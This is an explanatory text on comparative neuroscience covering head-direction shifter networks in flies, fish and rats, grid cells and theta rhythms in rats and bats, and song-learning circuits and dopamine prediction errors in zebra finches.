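In earlier shifter models, activity in one shifter ring fell as it rose in the other. Mei and colleagues showed that only the difference in activity between the rings has to be proportional to turning velocity. Suppose a cell in each shifter ring fires 10 spikes per second when the animal is still. During a counterclockwise turn, the rates could change to 15 and 5, as in the earlier models, or to 25 and 15. The difference is 10 in both cases, so the bump moves equally fast. But in the second case, the cells fire least when the animal is still, so a graph of their firing rate against turning velocity is V-shaped.

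The two shifter rings are mirror images, so a counterclockwise shifter cell that fires at 25 in a counterclockwise turn should fire at 15 in an equally fast clockwise turn. An experimenter can therefore recognise a shifter cell from its own activity, without knowing where it lies or what it connects to. To do this, Mei and colleagues fitted the following equation to each cell:

activity = β₁|ω| + β₂ω + β₃cos(Δθ) + c + noise

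Here ω is turning velocity, positive for counterclockwise turns, and |ω| is turning speed. Δθ is the angle between the current heading and the cell's preferred heading, and c is the baseline. If we ignore heading and set ω to 1 for the counterclockwise turn and −1 for the clockwise one, the cell in the example has c = 10, β₁ = 10 and β₂ = 5. The equation then gives 10 + 10 + 5 = 25 for the counterclockwise turn and 10 + 10 − 5 = 15 for the clockwise one.

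Mei and colleagues assigned cells with a significantly positive β₂ to a counterclockwise ring, those with a significantly negative β₂ to a clockwise ring, and all others to a symmetric ring, which corresponds to the fly's compass cells. Roughly equal numbers of clockwise and counterclockwise cells would indicate a shifter network. If almost no cells had a significant β₂, Zhang's model would remain possible. A V shape alone cannot distinguish the two models, because the researchers could build versions of both in which activity rises with turning speed.

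Mei and colleagues first tried the method on recordings that Turner-Evans and colleagues had made from 14 flies, where the cell types were already known from anatomy. The recordings covered 448 small regions. Half contained EPG cells, a quarter contained PEN cells from one side, and a quarter contained PEN cells from the other. Mei and colleagues classified the regions from their activity alone and compared the results with the anatomical labels. They then classified 2,194 cells from 27 of Petrucco's fish, leaving out four fish that had turned too little in one direction.

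| Ring assigned by the regression | Correct in flies | Correct by chance | Share of cells in fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 78.7% | 25% | 33.7% |
| Counterclockwise | 81.6% | 25% | 33.1% |
| Symmetric | 69.9% | 50% | 33.2% |

The percentages for flies are the average share of regions assigned to a ring that actually belonged to it. The method was least accurate for the symmetric ring, where about three in ten of the assigned regions were shifter cells. This is probably because that group includes every cell whose preference for one direction was too weak to detect.

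Checking the method on flies before using it on fish is a good way around the extrapolator's circle. Mei and colleagues needed only a sign of the mechanism that they could measure in both animals and had seen work in one, so they could do without the fish's wiring diagram. Tests on flies showed that the method detects shifter cells where they exist. The researchers had to rely on simulations to check that it would find none in an animal that moves its compass by changing synapses, because biologists have not established that any animal does. In every simulated network of Zhang's original type, the bump kept the same shape and peak firing rate at all the turning speeds they tried.

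### Three hidden rings, or a misleading signal

The fish had nearly equal numbers of clockwise and counterclockwise cells, as a shifter network predicts. As in flies, most cells (2,053 of 2,194) also had V-shaped responses, meaning they were more active at higher turning speeds. Mei and colleagues conclude that the fish's single anatomical ring contains three intermingled rings.

They also explain why nobody had noticed the separate rings in fish. In flies, the bumps in the three rings drift apart during fast turns. The same drift in fish would widen the combined bump, but the bump did not widen. Mathematically, the bumps can stay together if shifter cells connect to their own ring in the same way as to the other shifter ring. Both shifter rings then receive the same input from the network, and any gap between their bumps dies away. In that case, the only sign of separate rings is the turning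 preferences of individual cells.

The researchers give two reasons for caution. The first is that light from neighbouring neurons may have contaminated the recordings. Nearby neurons that do not signal heading have similar turning preferences, so a head-direction cell might look like a shifter cell only because some of their light leaked into its recording.

The positions of the cells do not remove this doubt. The clockwise cells lay on average about 23 micrometres further right than the counterclockwise cells, though the difference varied considerably between fish. This could be a rudimentary version of the fly's separation between left and right. But Petrucco and colleagues had found groups of neurons just behind the compass that are active during swims towards their own side. If signals from neurons like these leaked into the recordings, they would produce the same bias.

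The second reason is that a more elaborate version of Zhang's model could still be correct. Turning signals might change the synapses in a way that both moves the bump and alters its height. The cells would then respond differently to left and right turns, but this difference would be a side effect and not the cause of the bump's movement. Mei and colleagues prefer the shifter network because it is simpler. In their model of the fish, the strongest connections between shifter cells join cells whose preferred directions are slightly less than 180 degrees apart, and the strongest connections to the symmetric ring join cells exactly 180 degrees apart. A sufficiently detailed connectome could confirm or refute this, as could experiments that use light to switch the supposed shifter cells on or off.

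The uneven mix of preferred directions in the fish is also a problem for a textbook ring attractor, which is the same all the way round. In the fish, clockwise cells mostly represent one half of the circle and counterclockwise cells the other. Adjusting the synapses can compensate, but the network then tolerates less error. Of 1,296 simulated networks, 246 tracked the fish's heading accurately when the preferences were even, but only 54 did when they were uneven.

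The Bernstein Network's press release, *Convergent evolution of mechanisms for spatial navigation* (2026), quotes Mei as saying that the three rings "behave just like the fly circuit". It does not mention the possible signal leak or the more elaborate version of Zhang's model. In the paper's summary, the researchers also state firmly that the fish has three intermingled rings, but in the discussion they call its shifter mechanism "presumed" and explain both reasons for caution.

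If they are right, flies and fish probably evolved the mechanism separately. The cells that Petrucco and colleagues recorded are all inhibitory, whereas the fly's EPG and PEN cells excite their targets, so the two animals share the algorithm and the arrangement of the rings, but not the cells. The match is less striking than it sounds, because the comparison involved only two candidate mechanisms. If each were equally likely to evolve, two unrelated lineages would match half the time.

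### The extension to rats

Mei and colleagues argue from the published responses of rat neurons that rats have a shifter network too. In *The head-direction signal is generated from two types of head direction cells*, Taube, Butler and colleagues (2025) recorded from the lateral mammillary nucleus and the dorsal tegmental nucleus, two deep brain areas where models place the rat's ring attractor. Some head-direction cells there also responded to turning velocity, either equally in both directions or more in one, and others responded only to heading. The cells that a shifter network needs are therefore present in the right areas, but their connections are still unknown, and an elaborate synapse-changing model could explain their responses as well as it explains those in fish.

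The result of such a test also depends on where researchers record. Taube and colleagues found that head-direction cells in the anterodorsal thalamus, which receives the compass signal from these deeper areas, rarely respond to turning velocity. Researchers who applied the regression only to the thalamus would find few shifter cells and might wrongly conclude that rats lack them.

Fish and rats may well have inherited their compass from a common ancestor. The rat's dorsal tegmental nucleus develops from the same segment of the embryonic hindbrain as the region that contains the fish's compass. Both regions consist of neurons that release GABA, and both exchange connections with the interpeduncular nucleus. A shared origin would make it more reasonable to apply the fish result to rats, but the rat would then not be a third independent case of the mechanism evolving.

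### Different compasses among insects

Findings in the fly do not fully carry over to other insects. The fly's ellipsoid body is a closed ring, but in most insects the structure is an open crescent, so a bump of activity that reaches one end must reappear at the other. Pisokas and colleagues (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, used the shapes of neurons in fruit flies and desert locusts to work out how each circuit is probably connected. They found that both circuits could function as a ring of eight units. Activity takes three connections to cross the gap in the locust, but the equivalent step in the fly takes only one.

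The circuits also differed in their inhibition. Inhibitory cells called Delta7 branch throughout their part of the compass in the fly but leave gaps in the locust. Pisokas and colleagues inferred that each Delta7 cell inhibits all the others in the fly but only the more distant ones in the locust. In simulations, the fly's pattern of inhibition let the compass respond faster to turns, while extra excitatory loops made the locust's compass less sensitive to noise.

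Synapse counts complicate this contrast. Gillet (2026) explains in *Building a connectome of the insect brain's navigational center* that, in the fly connectome, a Delta7 cell receives its strongest EPG input far from its output sites, and this input weakens gradually towards them. Inhibition in the fly is therefore less uniform than the spread of the branches suggested, and the two insects may differ less than the 2020 models did.

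Other insects have many of the same parts. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* reports on EPG cells and the closely related PEG cells in a mantis, a cockroach, a locust, an earwig, an army ant and a sweat bee, species separated by more than 400 million years of evolution. In the bumblebee, *A projectome of the bumblebee central complex* found roughly as many EPG and PEN cells per column as in the fly, with the same one-step offset between them. The main difference was at the ends of the crescent, where the bumblebee must close its ring.

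The finer wiring is less consistent across species. Gillet summarises a study led by Marcel Sayre of a sweat bee, the honeybee, an army ant and a jumper ant. All four have much the same cell types as the fly, and the cells reach the same places, but the feedback loops that sustain the bump differ. In the sweat bee, EPG and PEG cells excite each other directly, while in the fly the signal passes through PEN cells. A computer model built from the sweat bee's anatomy still worked as a ring attractor. *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Dall'Osto and colleagues, 2024) had shown mathematically that many different circuits can encode direction. Someone who knew only the fly could therefore predict a bee's ring attractor and the cells that form it, but would get some of the connections wrong.

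Insects may not all move the bump in the same way. In the locust model of Pisokas and colleagues, stimulating the PEN cells on one side of the brain moves the bump, as it does in their fly model. Pabst and colleagues (2024), in *A computational model for angular velocity integration in a locust heading circuit*, propose instead that turning signals change the strength of the locust's synapses, much as Zhang suggested for rats. Mei, Lavian and colleagues (2024), in *To add or to multiply?*, an early report of the zebrafish work, presented this proposal as the rival to the fly's three rings. Their regression could help decide between the two locust models, because it requires only recordings of head-direction cells while the animal turns in both directions.

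## Grid cells in rats and bats, compared by recording

Grid cells track where an animal is. Each grid cell fires at many places in a room, and on flat ground those places form a lattice of equilateral triangles. In rats, grid cells occur together with a brain rhythm called theta, so researchers could not tell whether the rhythm helps produce the grid. *Grid cells without theta oscillations in the entorhinal cortex of bats* (Yartsev, Witter and Ulanovsky, 2011) investigated this question by recording from bats.

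### Grid cells and theta oscillations

A team led by May-Britt and Edvard Moser discovered grid cells in 2004 and 2005 in the rat's medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a lattice across the floor. The lattices of neighbouring cells have the same spacing and tilt but are shifted relative to one another, so together the cells cover the whole floor. Place cells in the hippocampus usually fire at only one or two places in an arena a metre across. Grid cells may help an animal work out its position from its own movements.

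Theta is a rise and fall in voltage, 4 to 10 times per second, that an electrode picks up from many neurons at once. According to *Hippocampal Neurophysiology Across Species* (Las and Ulanovsky, 2014), theta is continuous while a rat or mouse runs. Most rat grid cells fire in time with it. As the rat crosses one of the places where a grid cell fires, called a firing field, the cell fires earlier and earlier in the theta cycle. This shift, called phase precession, gives a more precise measure of the rat's position than the firing rate does.

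### Two explanations of the grid

Oscillatory interference models build the grid from rhythms that drift in and out of step, much as two musical notes of nearly the same pitch produce a slow beat. One rhythm has a baseline frequency f₀. Another speeds up when the animal moves in a preferred direction:

f = f₀ + βv cos(θ)

Here v is the animal's speed, θ is the angle between its movement and the preferred direction, and β is a constant. Since v cos(θ) is the speed in the preferred direction, the second rhythm completes β more cycles than the baseline for every centimetre the animal moves in that direction.

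Suppose f₀ is 8 cycles per second and β is 0.02 cycles per centimetre. If a rat runs in the preferred direction at 25 centimetres per second, the second rhythm rises to 8.5 cycles per second. It gains a full cycle on the first every 2 seconds, while the rat runs 50 centimetres. At 50 centimetres per second, the second rhythm rises to 9 cycles per second and gains a cycle every second, again over 50 centimetres. A cell that fired only when the two rhythms were in step would therefore fire in parallel bands 50 centimetres apart, however fast the rat ran. *From A to Z* explains that rhythms whose preferred directions differ by multiples of 60 degrees produce a pattern with sixfold symmetry. In this example, the bands cross in a triangular lattice whose neighbouring points are about 58 centimetres apart (50 × 2 ÷ √3).

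The rival explanation extends the ring attractor from the previous section to a sheet of cells. Several bumps of activity on the sheet shift together as the animal moves, and a cell fires whenever a bump reaches it. The network does not need a rhythm to do this.

### Why experiments on rats could not decide

In 2011, two groups tried to distinguish between the models by abolishing theta and seeing whether the grid remained. They inactivated the medial septum, a region that probably sets the pace of theta in rodents. Both theta and the grid broke down, which seemed to support the interference model.

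Yartsev and colleagues pointed out that the firing rates of the grid cells had also dropped, by more than 40% on average and by as much as fivefold in some cases. Removing a major input can push an attractor network into a state in which it no longer forms a grid, so both models could explain the result.

### Grid cells in crawling bats

Recording from Egyptian fruit bats avoids this problem, because their hippocampus has place cells but no continuous theta. Yartsev and colleagues recorded from the medial entorhinal cortex of three bats as they crawled around a 117 × 117 cm arena looking for food. They scored how well each neuron's firing map matched itself when rotated by 60 degrees, and compared this with scores from shuffled data. Of 70 neurons, 25 qualified as grid cells.

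The bats' grid cells closely resembled those of rats. Neighbouring cells shared the same spacing and tilt, the spacing increased with distance from the upper border of the region, and the cells fired more when the bat moved faster. The region also contained head-direction cells and cells that fired along the arena's walls, as it does in rats.

But theta appeared only in short bouts, 92% of which lasted a second or less, with an average of 37 seconds between them. The firing of 24 of the 25 grid cells showed no theta rhythm, and neither did the combined activity of neurons at 17 sites with grid cells. Removing all the theta bouts from the data did not significantly change the regularity of any cell's grid. Only about 4% of a typical grid cell's spikes had occurred during the bouts.

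Yartsev and colleagues concluded that they had disproved a major class of models. Removing the theta bouts from the data is a weaker test than preventing them in the bat, because an occasional bout could still correct errors in the grid. Even so, something other than continuous theta would have to maintain the grid for the half-minute or so between bouts.

### The dispute over hidden rhythms

*Models of grid cells and theta oscillations* (Barry, Bush and colleagues, 2012) argued that the bats might have a theta rhythm that the recordings could not reveal. The bats crawled at an average of 3.7 centimetres per second, compared with 17.6 for the rats in Barry and colleagues' own data. The peak firing rate of the bats' grid cells averaged 0.56 spikes per second, compared with 5.14 in the rats. At the bats' rate, about 14 theta cycles pass between one spike and the next, which leaves few closely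 spaced spikes to reveal a rhythm.

To test this, Barry and colleagues made rat data resemble bat data. They kept only the periods when the rats moved slowly and deleted spikes at random until the firing rates matched. The share of cells with a significant theta rhythm fell from 58% to 2%. They also simulated an interference model at the bats' low firing rates. Theta-rhythmic inputs produced the grid, but the simulated cells' spikes showed no detectable rhythm. They suggested that interference might have set up the grid while the bats were learning about the arena, and that familiar landmarks then maintained it.

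In a reply published alongside the criticism, Yartsev and colleagues objected to matching the speeds because a bat moving at 3.7 centimetres per second is actively crawling, whereas a rat at that speed is almost still, and theta is weak in still rats. When Barry and colleagues matched only the firing rates, 14% of the rat cells remained rhythmic. Interference models require every grid cell to be rhythmic, so Yartsev and colleagues counted only the 58% of rat cells that were rhythmic before the matching. Of those, 24% (14 ÷ 58) remained detectably rhythmic, compared with one bat cell in 25.

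The choice between these percentages matters because the sample is small. If each bat cell had a 14% chance of showing a hidden rhythm, a sample of 25 would contain at most one such cell about 12% of the time, compared with about 1% of the time if the chance were 24%. The single-cell recordings from 2011 were therefore good evidence against hidden theta only if the rhythmic rat cells were the right comparison. The reply added that newer interference models use networks of linked oscillators and predict a rhythm across the whole network, which the combined recordings had not shown.

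In *Bat and Rat Neurons Differ in Theta-Frequency Resonance*, Heys, MacLeod and colleagues (2013) avoided the problem of low firing rates by testing neurons in brain slices. They injected currents oscillating at different frequencies and measured which frequency changed each cell's voltage most. In rats, neurons from the second layer of the medial entorhinal cortex responded most strongly at about 8.5 cycles per second, within the theta range. Similar-looking neurons in bats responded most strongly at about 1.7 cycles per second. At their best frequency, the rat cells' response was 1.47 times the reference level, while the bat cells' was only 1.10 times. The difference arose because a current that flows when the cell's voltage becomes more negative is weaker and slower in bats.

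This result supported the claim that bats lack theta but raised the possibility that their grid cells use a slower rhythm. The evidence for a slower rhythm was slight because the bat cells hardly favoured any frequency. Heys and colleagues noted that such weak resonance would make it harder to generate a grid. Their experiment also did not rule out rhythms that reach grid cells from other neurons.

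### Timing without a regular rhythm

Eliav, Geva-Sagiv and colleagues (2018), in *Nonoscillatory Phase Coding and Synchronization in the Bat Hippocampal Formation*, addressed both objections by searching for rhythms between 1 and 20 cycles per second in a wider range of cells. Of their 166 bat cells, 93 came from flying bats and 44 were interneurons, which are mostly inhibitory, fire up to about 60 times per second, and follow theta strongly in rodents.

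For each cell, the researchers counted how often two spikes were separated by each interval up to 2 seconds. A cell that follows theta has peaks in this count about every 120 milliseconds. One test for this pattern fitted a fading wave to the counts, and the other measured the strength of each frequency in them. Of 409 rat cells, 310 passed the first test, 332 passed the second and 273 passed both. Of the 166 bat cells, 14 passed the first test, 9 passed the second and none passed both.

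These results make a hidden rhythm in the bat's hippocampus very unlikely, because the interneurons fired often enough to reveal one. The evidence about grid cells is less direct. Only 25 of the 166 cells were grid cells, all from crawling bats, and apparently none qualified for the first test. The case that bat grid cells lack a rhythm therefore relies partly on the other cells, which in rodents share the theta rhythm with grid cells.

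The voltage in the bat's hippocampus rises and falls at irregular intervals. Eliav and colleagues treated the time from one trough to the next as one cycle, however long it lasted, and found that 19 of 43 principal cells (the main excitatory neurons) in the hippocampus and 5 of 25 grid cells fired at a consistent point in the cycle. The hippocampal cells tended to fire just after the trough, as they do in rats. Seven of 30 place cells also showed phase precession, and in a separate analysis the timing of spikes carried information about position in 16 of 42.

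Synchrony and phase coding therefore appear in both rats and bats, but the regular rhythm appears only in rats. Synchrony and phase coding were less common in bats than in rats, where published studies found that 84 to 97% of comparable hippocampal cells fire at a consistent phase.

The irregular fluctuations are also compatible with a modified interference model. The number of cycles one rhythm gains on another depends only on the difference between their frequencies, so the baseline frequency f₀ could vary. But if it dropped from 8 to 3 cycles per second, the other rhythm in the earlier example would have to drop from 8.5 to 3.5 at the same moment. Eliav and colleagues considered such precise matching possible but less likely than another explanation of phase precession, in which gradually increasing excitation overcomes fluctuating inhibition earlier in each successive cycle.

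Bush and Burgess, who were among the critics of the 2011 study, later developed the idea that phase coding does not need a regular rhythm. In *Advantages and detection of phase coding in the absence of rhythmicity* (2020), they simulated 200 grid cells and timed their spikes against irregular voltages recorded from the hippocampus of people with epilepsy. The cells kept their phase precession even though their spikes showed no regular rhythm. But they built the grid into the simulation, so the result does not show that interference could produce a grid from irregular fluctuations.

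### What hybrid models keep

Researchers also tested the models in rodents without removing theta, by recording the voltage inside neurons. *How to build a grid cell* (Schmidt-Hieber and Häusser, 2014) reviews such recordings from mice running along a virtual track. When a mouse entered a cell's firing field, the cell's voltage rose and stayed high until the mouse left, with theta waves on top of this slow rise. The size of the rise determined how often the cell fired, and the theta waves determined when each spike occurred.

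An attractor network predicts a sustained rise in a grid cell's voltage when a bump of activity reaches the cell. Interference models have difficulty producing a slow rise because they predict that the cell fires when several rhythms briefly coincide within a theta cycle. Schmidt-Hieber and Häusser warn that other network models might also predict the slow rise. Interference models do explain well why the cell's theta waves and spikes both shift earlier as the mouse crosses the cell's firing field.

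Hybrid models use an attractor network to hold the animal's position and use oscillations to time the spikes. Some give oscillations a larger role. In *A Model Combining Oscillations and Attractor Dynamics*, cells with rhythmic input from the medial septum pass signals to the grid cells according to the animal's heading. The bat recordings are compatible with a hybrid model in which theta's only role in rodents is to time spikes, but they are harder to reconcile with a model that needs a regular theta rhythm to update the animal's position, unless bats use a different mechanism.

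### Grid cells in flying bats

Most studies of grid cells in rodents had used animals running on flat surfaces, where each cell's firing fields form a triangular lattice. Several theorists predicted that the lattice would become a regular three-dimensional one in flight. Ginosar, Aljadeff and colleagues tested this in *Locally ordered representation of 3D space in the entorhinal cortex* (2021), using four Egyptian fruit bats flying in a room 5.8 metres long, 4.6 wide and 2.7 high. The team recorded from 125 cells, 66 of which had at least ten firing fields.

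The researchers compared each of these 66 cells' fields with about three million versions of the two densest regular ways to pack spheres, one of which is the usual way to stack oranges. Three cells fitted one lattice significantly, about as many as expected by chance, and none fitted the other. The angles between neighbouring fields showed no sign of any other lattice.

However, in 14 to 20 of the 66 cells, depending on how the researchers shuffled the data for comparison, the distances between neighbouring fields were more uniform than expected by chance. Ginosar and colleagues called these cells three-dimensional grid cells, though they found no sharp division between them and the other cells with many fields.

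They reproduced the patterns on flat ground and in flight with a model from physics, in which firing fields behave like particles that repel each other when close and attract each other when further apart. The energy of two fields at a distance r is

E(r) = 4ε[(r₀/r)¹² − (r₀/r)⁶]

where ε sets the strength of the interaction and r₀ sets its scale. If r₀ is 1 metre, the energy is lowest at about 1.12 metres, so the fields tend to settle at that distance. With some random noise, the model produced a triangular lattice in a very low room but only local order in a high one. The change occurred at about the height where a second layer of fields could fit.

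Geometry makes this difference plausible. Six equilateral triangles fit exactly around a point, so equal distances between neighbours on a floor extend into a lattice. Regular tetrahedra, the three-dimensional equivalent, cannot fill space because five of them around a shared edge leave a gap of about 7 degrees.

The bats became too exhausted to cover enough ground in both conditions, so the researchers could not record the same cells during flight and crawling. They therefore did not show that a single cell switches from a lattice to local order. Their model also describes how the fields are arranged without identifying the neurons or synapses responsible. Existing attractor models would need substantial changes to produce local order without a lattice, so the results from flying bats are a problem for these models, which the results from crawling bats had seemed to support.

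The textbook description of a grid cell came from rodents and thus depended partly on the flat ground they moved on. A researcher looking only for a regular lattice would have concluded that flying bats have no grid cells. The bats' cells preserved the uniform spacing between neighbouring fields better than they preserved the lattice.

### A species difference in place of an experiment

Yartsev and colleagues compared species instead of inactivating the medial septum, so they did not risk disrupting the network in the bat's brain by removing an input. But rats and bats differ in many ways besides theta that an experimenter would try to keep constant, including their senses, their speed on the ground and the firing rates of their grid cells.

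These differences matter less for a claim about bats alone. If bats have grids without continuous theta, their grids do not need it. Applying the result to rats also assumes that both species make grids in the same way. If they do not, rats could still rely on interference while bats use an attractor network.

Yartsev and colleagues defended the assumption by pointing out that rats and bats have similar anatomy and similar grid cells. Similar grids are weak support, because two different mechanisms could produce the same grid in rats. Anatomy is better evidence, but Heys and colleagues found that neurons of similar shape in the same region have different electrical properties in rats and bats. They also raised the possibility that grid cells evolved separately in the two lineages. Even common ancestry would not guarantee a shared mechanism, since octopuses and cuttlefish inherited the same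 learning centre but change different synapses in it.

Evidence from other mammals makes it less likely that grid cells in general depend on continuous theta. Las and Ulanovsky report that monkeys have grid-like cells that respond to where the animal is looking, and that theta in monkeys is also weak and intermittent. In cats, theta is strongest when the animal sits still and follows prey with its eyes. Fast hippocampal ripples, which occur mainly during sleep and rest, are very similar in rodents, bats and primates, so findings about ripples in rats are more likely to apply to other mammals than findings about theta.

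Recordings from inside mouse neurons are stronger evidence than the bat results against interference as the source of the grid in rodents, because they do not rely on the assumption that bats and rodents share a mechanism. Similar recordings from bats would help test that assumption. If the voltage of a bat's grid cell also rose slowly across each firing field, that would strengthen the case for applying the bat results to rats.

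## Songbirds and mammals, compared by lesion and recording

Silencing the medial septum in rats disrupted both grid cells and the theta rhythm, which made the result hard to interpret. Silencing LMAN, a small cluster of neurons, in a young songbird has a narrower effect. The bird keeps singing, but its song varies much less from one attempt to the next. Songbird researchers have therefore proposed that circuits through the basal ganglia help animals learn by making their movements vary, and others have looked for the same effect in mammals. Researchers have also carried a finding about dopamine neurons in the opposite direction, from monkeys to finches.

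### How a zebra finch learns its song

Most of these experiments use zebra finches, whose males learn to sing by copying adults. *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) reports that a young male starts making quiet, poorly structured sounds at about 30 days of age and has usually memorised its tutor's song by 35 days. From about 40 to 90 days it sings recognisable syllables that still vary in sound and order, and after that its song hardly changes.

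Two pathways control singing. In the motor pathway, a region called HVC excites a region called RA, which drives the brainstem neurons that control breathing and the vocal organ. The second pathway, the learning loop, also starts in HVC but reaches RA indirectly, through Area X (part of the basal ganglia), then the thalamus, then LMAN.

In 1984 Sarah Bottjer and colleagues destroyed LMAN in zebra finches. Juveniles then failed to develop normal songs, but adults kept singing the songs they had already learned. One explanation was that the loop compares the song a bird hears itself sing with its memory of the tutor's song.

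Scharff and Nottebohm (1991), in *A Comparative Study of the Behavioral Deficits following Lesions of Various Parts*, found that the effect of damaging the loop depended on which part was damaged. The loop therefore seems to have more than that one job, since otherwise damage to any part of it should have the same effect as deafening the bird. Juveniles without LMAN soon settled on a monotonous song that repeated a single group of notes. Those with damage to Area X sang rambling series of long, variable notes and never settled on a stable song. Deafened juveniles also sang unstable songs. Scharff and Nottebohm concluded that LMAN keeps the song circuit changeable, though only four of their birds had LMAN lesions.

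### Silencing LMAN for a few hours

After a permanent lesion of LMAN, the song might have become monotonous because RA had changed, rather than because the bird had lost LMAN's signals. Birds may not sing for several days after surgery, and *Lesions of an avian forebrain nucleus that disrupt song development* (1999) reports that removing LMAN alters the synapses in RA.

Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005), in *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, avoided this problem by injecting LMAN with tetrodotoxin, a poison that temporarily stops neurons firing. The birds usually sang again within 90 minutes, and their songs were already much less variable. By the next day the variability had returned.

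To measure variability, the researchers used software that scores the similarity of two sounds from 0 to 100. Identical syllables score 100, and syllables from unrelated birds score about 50. If S is the average similarity between renditions of one syllable, its variability is

V = (100 − S) ÷ (100 − 50)

A value of 0 means all renditions are identical, and 1 means they differ as much as syllables from unrelated birds. For 25 syllables from six juveniles, the average value fell from 0.46 to 0.26 when LMAN was silent, which corresponds to a rise in similarity from 77 to 87. The order of the syllables also became about as regular as in adult song.

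Tetrodotoxin also blocks axons that pass through the injected area, so the researchers repeated the experiment in two birds with muscimol, which silences neurons but spares passing axons. Variability fell from 0.43 to 0.27. Injecting tetrodotoxin into a neighbouring nucleus, 1.25 millimetres away, had no significant effect on syllable variability.

These results show that the juvenile's normal variability depends on LMAN, but LMAN might only amplify noise that arises in RA. Recordings make LMAN a more likely source of the variability. Neurons that run from LMAN to RA fired differently each time the bird sang, with an average correlation between renditions of only 0.05, compared with 0.90 for motor pathway neurons in adults. Blocking the type of receptor through which LMAN excites RA also reduced variability, from 0.47 to 0.31. But HVC uses some of the same receptors, so Ölveczky and colleagues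 could not rule out that LMAN regulates noise within RA.

LMAN also affects adult song. A syllable's pitch normally varies more from one rendition to the next when a male sings alone than when he sings to a female. Mimi Kao and Michael Brainard found that removing LMAN eliminated this difference by making solo song less variable. *Basal ganglia circuits, social context, and song plasticity* reports that LMAN neurons fire in variable bursts during solo song and in precisely timed single spikes during courtship song. In *Contributions of an avian basal ganglia-forebrain circuit to real-time modulation of song* (2005), Kao, Allison Doupe and Brainard stimulated LMAN at chosen moments during a song and immediately changed features such as pitch. LMAN can therefore alter a song while the bird is singing it, which it must be able to do if it is a source of the variability.

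*Estimating the motor exploration in reinforcement learning*, published in 2025, uses a model to divide variation in pitch into exploration, which the bird can learn from, and other fluctuations, which it cannot. In that analysis, LMAN lesions removed only the exploration.

### What Area X contributes

LMAN receives signals from the basal ganglia but is part of the pallium. Birds and mammals probably evolved their pallial sensory circuits separately, whereas they inherited their basal ganglia from a common ancestor. A claim that the basal ganglia generate variability should therefore rest on evidence from Area X, and that evidence is more mixed.

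Destroying Area X in nine adult finches made each syllable's average pitch vary less between renditions, but this variation recovered within two weeks. The lesions had a lasting effect on a faster variation, in which pitch wavers about 20 to 30 times per second within a single syllable. LMAN lesions reduce both kinds. The variation between renditions may therefore arise in LMAN, or other parts of the circuit may learn to produce it after Area X is destroyed. This variation isn't enough for learning, because birds without Area X do not adjust their pitch when experimenters penalise certain pitches.

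A neighbouring, parallel loop affects song differently. It ends in mMAN, which sends signals to HVC and which Ölveczky and colleagues had used as a control. In *Lesions in a songbird vocal circuit increase variability in song syntax*, Koparkar, Warren and colleagues (2024) destroyed all or most of mMAN in seven adult Bengalese finches, whose syllables normally follow one another in a flexible order. The syllables sounded much the same afterwards, but their order became more variable. In earlier work on adult zebra finches, mMAN lesions had affected how birds started a song but not how they continued it. Even within finches, then, a researcher who knew only about LMAN would wrongly predict the effect of destroying mMAN.

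### Dopamine errors, from monkeys to finches

Variation helps an animal learn only if its brain can tell which attempts were better. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed how dopamine neurons in monkeys could supply this information. These neurons fire more when a monkey gets juice it did not expect and less when expected juice fails to arrive. Their activity resembles a reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward predicted. A learner can use the error to improve its next prediction:

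new prediction = old prediction + α × error

Here α sets the speed of learning. If the monkey expects 0.5 units of juice and gets 1, the error is 0.5. With α at 0.2, the next prediction is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6.

A finch practising alone gets no reward such as juice, and a note is right only if it is the one the bird was trying to sing at that moment. To apply the theory to song, researchers had to replace the reward with how well a sound matches an internal target, and the predicted reward with how well the bird expects to match that target.

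Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, tested this version by making birds hear mistakes they had not made. A computer recognised a chosen syllable as the bird sang it and, on a random 44% of renditions, played a 50-millisecond sound over it. The sound was either a misplaced piece of the bird's own song or a synthetic sound resembling the song's noisier parts. Birds treat such sounds as errors. When the researchers distorted only high-pitched or only low-pitched versions of a syllable, the birds shifted their pitch to avoid the distortion.

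The team recorded from 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that supplies dopamine to Area X. In 17 of them, firing fell by an average of 75% after a distorted syllable. When the computer left the syllable alone, the same neurons fired 77% more just after the distortion would have come. Thirteen of the 14 neurons confirmed to send axons to Area X behaved this way.

An undistorted syllable is normal song, so a neuron that only detected mistakes would not respond to it. The extra firing makes sense if the bird had come to expect distortion. In ten birds, the researchers distorted one syllable 49% of the time and another 20% of the time. If an undistorted syllable scores 1 and a distorted one scores 0, the bird should expect averages of 0.51 and 0.80. An undistorted syllable is therefore better than expected by 0.49 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. Firing rose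 by 67% and 22%, roughly in line with this prediction.

The same calculation predicts a larger drop in firing when the rarely distorted syllable goes wrong (−0.80 compared with −0.51), but the measured drops were similar, at 63% and 59%. Gadagkar and colleagues point out that dopamine neurons in mammals also scale weakly with negative errors. This may be partly because a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero.

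The neurons' response depends on the bird's own singing, not just on hearing an unpleasant noise. When the researchers played recordings of distorted and undistorted song to the same birds while they were silent, the neurons' activity did not differ between the two.

These experiments used artificial errors in adults that already knew their song. Kasdin and colleagues instead measured dopamine in Area X in six juveniles while they learned naturally. They studied 25 syllables in total, and scored each rendition of a syllable by how close it came to the bird's eventual adult version, compared with its previous 11 attempts. Dopamine rose after relatively good renditions for 24 of the syllables and fell after relatively bad ones for all 25. The dopamine response depended on recent attempts as well as the current one, as a prediction error should. The song also tended to move towards renditions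 that had come with more dopamine.

This measure may be circular. If dopamine reinforces whatever precedes it, the song will drift towards high-dopamine renditions, and those renditions will look good in hindsight whether or not the brain compared them with the tutor's song. In a separate analysis that partly addresses this problem, dopamine was higher when a juvenile's syllable contained an element of the tutor's song that the bird was still acquiring. In adults, other teams had already raised a syllable's pitch by activating dopamine axons in Area X after high-pitched renditions, but nobody had yet done a comparable experiment during development.

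The theory's algorithm carried over best, along with dopamine's role in conveying the error. The source of the reward did not carry over, and it is still unclear how the finch's brain compares a sound with its target. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) models how an animal could build such an error signal without external reward.

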